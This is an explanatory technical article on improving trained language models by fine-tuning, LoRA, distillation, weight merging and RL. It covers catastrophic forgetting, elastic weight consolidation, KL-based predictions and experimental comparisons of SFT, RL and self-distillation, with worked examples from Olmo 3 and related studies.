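# Improving a trained AI model by fine-tuning, distillation and branching: methods and limits

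## What it means to improve a model that is already trained

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs at each layer. Training sets these weights, and a developer can still change them after releasing the model. The developer can train the model further on new text, train it on another model's outputs, train specialised copies and merge them, or alter chosen weights directly. All of these methods start from a network that already works, so developers have to check how much of its earlier behaviour the model kept as well as what the change added.

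### Tokens, stages and costs

The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again, and many repetitions produce a whole answer. In training, the software compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really does come next in some text, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

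$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. Without the prompt, the same formula describes training on raw web text.

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the final weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pre-training uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs and code. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents then lets the model take in longer texts.

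Post-training follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and shifts probability towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

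The borders between stages are conventions. Mid-training, for example, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pre-training and post-training, with data more specialised than pre-training's and more plentiful than post-training's. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The order of stages also varies. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through RL before DPO.

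*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) behind each final training run of Olmo 3. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, has a "Think" variant that reasons at length before it answers and an "Instruct" variant that answers directly. Both variants build on all the training in the first four rows below.

| Stage (Olmo 3, 32B) | Tokens | GPU-hours |
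|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 |
| Mid-training, two parallel runs | 100 billion each | 29,058 |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion | 23,497 |
| SFT on reasoning examples, two runs | about 22 billion each | 18,070 |
| Think: DPO and RL | about 19 billion in RL | 96,561 |
| Instruct: SFT, DPO and RL | about 1.7 billion in SFT, 0.6 billion in RL | 7,128 |

These figures largely explain why developers change an existing model instead of retraining it. The earlier steps took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The last step to Instruct added less than 1% to that, and the last step to Think added about 9%. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. They put the total cost at $2.75 million. Retraining would also discard whatever users and testers had learned about the old model.

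The table somewhat understates how much compute post-training takes, because it leaves out unsuccessful attempts. Each attempt at changing a model takes little compute, but developers make many. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of all GPU-hours went to development, meaning searches for good settings, failed runs and side experiments. With development included, SFT, DPO and RL took about 21% of the total, compared with 9% when only the final runs are counted.

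### What exact copying allows

A checkpoint is a file containing all of a model's weights at one point in training. A developer can copy it exactly and train the copy separately, as a branch, without changing the original. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer also needs the order of the data and the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients, which the software uses to compute the next update).

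For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers downloaded the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training, along with its optimizer state. They ran mid-training from there on the published data sequence, but replaced chosen passages with substitutes. They then gave the treated model and a control the same post-training settings, so the replaced passages were the only intended difference between the two.

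Several branches can start from one checkpoint. The comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026) includes three post-training branches from the same 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base: Think, Instruct, and RL-Zero, which applies RL to the base without SFT. Any differences among the three must come from their training after the split.

Developers use the same technique to limit the damage from mistakes. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues trained four branches in parallel, each with a different learning rate (the size of the update steps), then spent about twelve hours evaluating and merging them before moving on. Rejecting a branch wastes the computing time used to train it but doesn't affect the model. The weak point is the evaluation, because developers may keep a branch with a defect that nobody tested for.

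### The methods

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, targeted dataset, by SFT or by RL. Full fine-tuning updates every weight.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher may be a larger model or another branch of the same model.

In branching and joining, developers train several branches of a model, each a specialist in one domain such as mathematics or tool use, and then combine them. Weight merging averages or adds the specialists' weights with no further training. Alternatively, developers can distil all the specialists into a single student.

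Direct editing changes a model without ordinary training. The researcher works out which weights matter for some fact or behaviour, computes a change to them and applies it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is fine-tuning with the original weights frozen, and it needs more explanation because so many of the experiments use it. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Hu and colleagues add to it a product $BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

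$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model they used as their large test case, $d$ can be 12,288. Full fine-tuning of a square matrix of that width adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact match of the original, and subtracting $BA$ later gives the original back. When they adapted just two kinds of matrix in GPT-3's attention layers, the file to be saved shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would fit in 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

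Whether such a small update is enough depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks (values of $r$) from 1 to 512. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary post-training size, high-rank LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, but it learned more slowly when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In RL, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to how little information RL provides. Scoring an answer right or wrong yields about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million parameters. The match with full fine-tuning depended on the choice of layers and learning rate. Adapting only the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done, worked markedly worse than adapting the other layers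 as well, and LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

Two fine-tuning methods can still change a model differently when they reach equal scores. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke down the weight matrices that each method produces into singular values and vectors (roughly, how strongly a matrix stretches its input, and in which directions). They found very different structures in the two methods' matrices.

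### How far a model has moved

The usual measure of distance between an old and a new model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the old model gives them (0.5, 0.5), and the new model gives them (0.9, 0.1). Then

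$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

The order matters because the sum weights each token by its probability under the distribution named first. The old model produces the second token half the time, and the new model's probability for it is five times smaller, so the first sum is large. The new model seldom produces that token, so the second sum gives the disagreement little weight. If the new model reached (1, 0), the first divergence would become infinite and the second would rise only to 0.69. The first divergence therefore heavily penalizes dropping anything the old model might have produced, while the second gives only a modest penalty even if the new model drops a great deal, provided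 that what it still produces was plausible before.

For a real model, the divergence is an average over many positions in many texts, and it depends on who wrote them. Training also depends on who wrote the text. It is on-policy when the model trains on text it generated itself, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. In RL, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the model's next-token probabilities. SFT on answers written by people or by another model is off-policy, while RL as described above is on-policy.

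The difference matters because a model in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Off-policy training teaches it to continue text from another source, where those mistakes may never occur. On-policy training covers the situations the model gets into, but it is slow because the model has to generate every example first. A complete response generated this way is called a rollout. For the Think variant of Olmo 3, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy used in its final DPO and RL stages to generating them. The processors that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time.

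In practice, the distinction is slightly less strict. To save time, the Olmo developers run generation and updating simultaneously, so some tokens come from weights that are slightly out of date. Thinking Machines' RL experiments correct for this kind of mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution by its probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

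### Forgetting, and what to measure

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add 1 to single digits and then to add 2. A single round of training on the second task ruined its answers on the first. Roger Ratcliff reported the same problem in network models of recognition memory a year later.

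This can happen because the training objective given earlier contains only the new examples. No term in it preserves the old abilities, and training changes the same weights that store them. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes mid-training as aiming to raise chosen abilities "while maintaining foundational competencies".

A developer therefore needs to measure the new ability, the old abilities, and any traits nobody meant to alter, both before and after changing a model.

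A higher test score after training doesn't always mean that the model has gained a new ability. Ettinger and colleagues point out that when test questions have leaked into a model's earlier training data, RL with meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as RL with correct ones. They therefore removed such overlaps from the RL-Zero data. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model over Qwen for some RL experiments because Qwen's pre-training was known to include data that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from RL itself.

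A trained model already has many abilities, and a developer can test only some of them. On *How2Bench*, a benchmark of how-to instructions from *How2Everything* (2026), the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 1.59 at the end of pre-training, 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after post-training. Post-training may have undone a little of the earlier gain, or the drop may be noise; one score per checkpoint is not enough to tell. Developers also tend to fit a model to the tests they watch. Ettinger and colleagues held back four benchmarks until Olmo 3 was ready for release.

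A trait is a behavioural tendency rather than an ability, such as how readily a model flatters, refuses or rambles. Traits are the hardest of the three to check because someone has to think of a trait before anyone can test for it. Answer length is an obvious one to test, and Morrison and colleagues reported that SFT on reasoning examples improved Instruct's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. But neither the mathematics score nor the word count would show a change in how the model treats a user in distress.

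### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what must or cannot happen if its assumptions hold. Thinking Machines counted bits to show that a rank-1 adapter has room for the information RL provides, but showing that training finds the right values required experiments.

Controlled training experiments provide the best evidence on causes because they change one thing and hold the rest equal. Most use models far smaller than those in commercial use, so their results may not hold for larger models. Developers take this risk too. The Olmo team, for example, worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the 32B model.

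Studies of a model's internals can reveal differences that test scores miss, as Shuttleworth and colleagues' comparison did. Predicting how a difference in the weights will affect behaviour is a separate problem, and usually a harder one.

Developers' reports are often the only evidence about the largest models and the models people use. These reports seldom include a control, and developers choose what to report. Even Ettinger and colleagues, who published far more than most, describe a model they selected after trying many others.

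## What theory predicts will be kept and lost

Most theory about changing a trained model concerns small changes. While the weights stay near their old values, simple formulas approximate how the model's losses and outputs change, and these formulas give predictions about forgetting, merging and distillation. A separate argument, based on probabilities instead of weights, predicts that on-policy RL will settle on a solution close to the starting model.

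### Forgetting depends on direction

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $L_A(\theta)$ for the loss on an old task A, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. Suppose training on A ended at $\theta_A$ and later training adds a change $\Delta$. Taylor's formula gives

$$L_A(\theta_A+\Delta) \approx L_A(\theta_A) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight, and $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss curves. If training on A reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and the middle term disappears. The loss on A then rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$.

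The size of an update is a poor guide to how much it raises the old loss, because the curvature can differ between weights. For example, a model might have two weights that don't interact, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.5 raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25, while the same move in the second weight raises it by 0.0125.

An obvious remedy is to make movement in steep directions expensive. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds an estimate of the damage to the loss on the new task B:

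$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters, and $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the loss along weight $i$. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, equal to the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. Near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives.

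Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. The data for A make some weight settings more probable than others, and that distribution can be used as the prior for training on B. Since nobody can compute this distribution exactly, they approximated it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A$, narrow along weights with a large $F_i$ and wide along the others. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the formula above.

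In the earlier example with two weights, suppose B's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1+\Delta_2-1)^2$. The loss is 0.5 before training, and any two changes that add up to 1 reduce it to 0.

| Training on B | Final change | B's loss | Rise in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on both weights | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| EWC with $\lambda = 1$ | (0.01, 0.90) | 0.004 | 0.04 |

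The equal penalty (5.05 is the average of the two curvatures) blocks the harmless change along with the harmful one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network trained to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled one way, then another. The network couldn't learn the second version properly under an equal penalty, but under EWC it learned new versions and kept the old ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn and scored it out of 10, where 10 meant human-level play on every game. The agent learned several games with EWC, but its score stayed below 1 without the penalty. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

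EWC is hard to apply to a large language model, even though $F_i$ can be computed. One problem is that the penalty treats each weight separately. Suppose two weights partly offset each other, with curvature 10 along each and a cross term of −9. Increasing both by 0.5 raises the old task's loss by 0.25, and increasing one while decreasing the other by 0.5 raises it by 4.75, but the diagonal estimate is 2.5 in both cases. The full matrix, which includes the cross terms, would fix this, but for 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries.

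A worse problem is that someone has to specify the old task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to measure, perhaps an unbounded number. A released model is also unlikely to be at a minimum of its pre-training loss, because mid-training and post-training have moved it, so the slope term can't be assumed to be zero. Even in a small image-classification test with a known old task, *RL's Razor* found that Fisher-weighted weight change accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

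### Why merging can work, and what one task vector does to another

A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared checkpoint. A developer can merge two specialists by adding both vectors to the checkpoint, which gives $\theta_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B$, or by averaging the two models' weights, which gives $\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_A+\tau_B)$.

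Either point might not be a working network, because a neural network's loss has many separate low regions, and a straight line between two good solutions often passes through areas of high loss. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the loss along the whole line between them stays at or barely above the loss of the worse endpoint. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey, gives two reasons why copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint often have this property. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the copies stay in the checkpoint's low-loss region. The copies also inherit the same internal layout, so a given weight has a related function in each.

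Song and Zheng also give a bound for averaging. If $\beta$ is the greatest curvature the loss has in any direction, then

$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{\beta}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Copies that have moved less from their shared start lie closer together, which tightens the bound. But the bound uses the steepest direction anywhere, and in a large network it may be far too loose to predict the result of a merge. The evidence for a connected region comes mainly from experiments that interpolated between models and measured the loss.

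Connectivity also concerns a single loss, but merging specialists involves at least two. Adding $\tau_B$ to specialist A moves A away from its optimum by $\tau_B$, so under the quadratic from the previous section, A's loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\tau_B^{\top}H_A\tau_B$. Averaging moves A by half the difference between the vectors and raises its loss by $\tfrac{1}{8}(\tau_B-\tau_A)^{\top}H_A(\tau_B-\tau_A)$.

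Let A have the curvatures 10 and 0.1 and the task vector (0.5, 0), which lowered its loss by 1.25 from the checkpoint's level.

| Task vector of B | Rise in A's loss if added | Rise in A's loss if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5): B changed the other weight | 0.0125 | 0.316 |
| (0.5, 0): B made the same change | 1.25 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0): B made the opposite change | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A rise of 1.25 erases everything A learned. Addition works when the specialists changed different weights, but overshoots when they learned the same thing. Averaging preserves a change that both specialists made but shrinks a change that only one made, which here loses A a quarter of its gain. Neither method works when the specialists made opposite changes to a weight that matters to both. No single mixing rule can therefore be best for every pair of specialists, and a developer can't determine which case applies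 from the task vectors alone, because the damage also depends on $H_A$.

### What a student picks up by imitation

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls, from outputs with no apparent connection to it. They also proved that if teacher and student share an initialisation (the same starting weights), a small enough gradient step towards imitating the teacher on any inputs does not move the student away from the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof in a few lines.

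Call the shared start $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher has since moved by a small $\Delta_T$. Choose some inputs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by

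$$\delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

This squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for the chosen inputs. The inputs enter only through $J$, so they affect how far the student moves towards the teacher but can't reverse the sign.

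A student that moves towards the teacher's weights also moves towards its trait if $\Delta_T$ was one small gradient step on a loss that rewards the trait, but this is not guaranteed in general. Under that condition, $\Delta_T$ points in the direction of steepest descent, so a student step with positive overlap also lowers the loss. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same conclusion for a network with one set of outputs for its task and an extra set that the student imitates. In the paper's single-step case, the student's change on the task equals the teacher's correction multiplied by a matrix of the form $MM^{\top}$, which can weaken or rotate the correction but never reverse it.

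The student's change can have a positive overlap with the teacher's whole change even if some weights move the wrong way. Suppose $J = (2, -1)$ and the teacher moved by (0.3, 0.1). The outputs differ by 0.5, so the student moves in the direction (1, −0.5). The overlap is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is positive, but the second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, so a trait that depended on that weight alone would get weaker.

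Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing. They taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to imitate only the teacher's answers on digits. In a narrow fully connected network, about 11% of the relevant change was visible through the digit outputs, and the student confused trousers and sandals 41% as often as the teacher did. In a small convolutional network, which processes images patch by patch, both figures were near zero. The teacher and student had started from the same weights in both cases.

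### Why on-policy RL should stay close

The argument in *RL's Razor* concerns answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, and otherwise gives one of two correct answers, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always right, this filtered one lies closest to the original. For any distribution $q$ over the correct answers $S$, and the model's original distribution $p$,

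$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. In the example the minimum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. SFT on examples that always use the rarer correct answer would also reach perfect accuracy, but 2.30 nats away.

Shenfeld and colleagues then show that a policy-gradient step, the usual update in RL, is a gradient step towards the filtered version of the model's current distribution. Training repeats this filtering and fitting. Under their assumptions, it converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ among the always-correct policies that the model can represent. SFT instead moves the model towards the distribution of its examples, however far that is from the old model.

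The assumptions are strong. The set of answers is finite, some policy the model can represent earns the full reward, each round of fitting is exact or nearly so, and the representable policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this last condition, so exact convergence may fail. The closest solution can also be far from the original model. If the original model is right once in a thousand attempts, the minimum KL divergence from it is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

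A small KL divergence on the new task also doesn't guarantee little forgetting. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, with $F$ computed on the new task's inputs, whereas forgetting depends on the curvature of the old task's loss. If two weights have curvatures of 0.1 and 10 on the new task but 10 and 0.1 on the old one, moving the first weight by 0.5 gives a KL of 0.0125 nats on the new task and raises the old task's loss by 1.25. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless report that KL on the new task tracks forgetting well, and say they lack a mechanistic account of why. Their best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$, the reverse of the divergence in their theorem, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the small image test.

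### Large steps, different starts and long training

The quadratic estimate fails once the curvature changes along the way. For example, if the old loss is $5x^2 + 20x^4$, its curvature at the minimum is 10. At a distance of 0.05, the quadratic estimate is about 1% too low. At 0.5, it predicts a rise of 1.25, but the true rise is 2.5. EWC's penalty and the merging table have the same error. Imitation has a similar limit. When Zhang and Chen moved the teacher further from the shared start, the student's accuracy first rose because the signal was stronger, then fell as the linear approximation broke down.

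Separate starting points are a more basic problem for merging. For example, a network might have two hidden units that each pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units flips the sign of every weight but leaves the function the same. Averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight zero, so the merged network always returns zero. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orderings, and nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same one. Researchers can reorder the units to match before averaging, but Song and Zheng note that mismatched activations may remain.

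The guarantee for imitation no longer holds when teacher and student start from different weights, because the same $J$ no longer describes both networks. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, a student that imitated unrelated outputs on noise reached 75% accuracy when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5%, about chance, when it started from different ones. Language models can show some transfer even from different starts, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that a shared start is a strict prerequisite is too strong for them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small language models on number lists from teachers biased towards an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, by a median of 35 percentage points. When both initialisation and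 data order differed, this happened in 19% of runs, still far more often than chance, with a median of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for three animals, but effects as small as those Tang and colleagues found would be easy to miss in so few tests.

The theorem doesn't cover long training, because its proof concerns one step and $J$ changes after it. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the overlap through a whole run on a small digit network. It was positive on 78% of steps but very small, with the two gradients almost perpendicular on average. When they removed the overlapping part from each update, the student imitated the teacher just as well, but its digit accuracy fell from 55% to 10%. So a weak effect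 did accumulate in that network. Li and colleagues explain such accumulation by assuming, without proof, that the disturbances average out over many steps. In language models, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that first-order predictions matched the effect of single updates, while the alignment rose and fell as the student changed.

Students that learn from sampled text get only a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), fresh samples reduce this noise, but more passes over the same samples can't.

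The RL theorem has the opposite limitation. It describes where training converges but does not predict how far a run has drifted if a developer stops it early. It also requires every answer to come from the current weights, which was only approximately true of the Olmo 3 runs. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL that departs from this condition.

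## Experiments on adding skills and facts by further training

The theory predicts that on-policy RL will stay close to the starting model, but the proof relies on assumptions that language models don't meet. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether RL causes less forgetting. They are also needed to choose a method when a developer has example answers but no way to score new ones.

### RL and SFT on the same tasks

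For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether it scores above or below the group's average. Answers were marked either right or wrong, and the objective did not penalise distance from the original model. The researchers measured what the language models forgot using six standard benchmarks, whose subjects included common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and code.

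Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, because a lower learning rate usually makes a model both learn less and forget less, so one run of each method would have shown little. They then compared the best old-task scores that each method reached at a given accuracy on the new task. The RL models' old-task scores barely changed as they learned, while the SFT models lost old abilities as they improved. The loss was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in old-task scores.

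To look for a predictor of forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train to convergence many times. They first trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different solutions could score perfectly. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against KL(old‖new) on the digit task, the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. The size of the weight change was a much weaker predictor. In the language models, the KL fit explained 71% of the variation.

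Two further tests separated the effect of this distance from that of the training algorithm. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfect labelling was closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So SFT can preserve old abilities if its examples don't move the model far from its original behaviour.

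RL also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry task, RL that ignored wrong answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers behaved like SFT. This suggests that the benefit comes from training on the model's own text. Other researchers had reported that RL changes only a few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer limited to a few weights, and performance stayed the same.

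A developer can monitor the KL measure during training because it needs only prompts from the new task. But the digit experiment had one new task and one old one, so it can't show that the same KL on two different new tasks leads to the same amount of forgetting. The language models were also small, and the six benchmarks didn't cover safety behaviour, which fine-tuning can also damage.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

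RL needs a way to score answers, and for many tasks a developer has only examples of good ones. For this case, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from an example in its prompt. Given a prompt $x$ and an expert's answer $c$, a training step works as follows:

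1. The student sees only $x$ and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees $x$ and $c$, along with an instruction to give an answer of its own. It computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's.

The student thus learns to answer as if it had seen the demonstration. With $\theta$ for the student's weights and $\phi$ for the teacher's, the loss is

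$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

A 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems without demonstrations and 100% when it acted as a teacher and saw the matching demonstration for each problem. Each demonstration contained the correct tool call, so the teacher could have reached 100% by copying, but Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. If KL predicts forgetting, imitating this teacher should cause less forgetting than imitating the demonstrations directly.

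The loss above uses reverse KL, which puts the student first, as the theory suggests. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from forward KL, which puts the teacher first. One reason may be that reverse KL is slow to teach something the student almost never writes, because it weights each correction by the student's own probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives the useful one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.6. The gradient on the student's raw score for that token then has size 0.6 under forward KL but only 0.007 under reverse KL.

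Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With SDFT, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, but with SFT its performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next. In a separate test, they trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, whereas SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses by 9%.

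SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student must write an answer at every training step. Its results depend on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry task, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though they had seen no text. Turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length also proved difficult.

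### When self-distillation forgets more than RL

A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher model receives feedback or a correct solution from an earlier attempt instead of an expert's demonstration. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO with GRPO by training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

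| Stage and method | Competition mathematics | Tool use | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.7 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| After mathematics: GRPO | 44.7 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| After mathematics: SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| After all four tasks: GRPO | 57.3 | 57.7 | 69.9 |
| After all four tasks: SDPO, frozen teacher | 34.4 | 9.9 | 52.6 |
| After all four tasks: SDPO, moving teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

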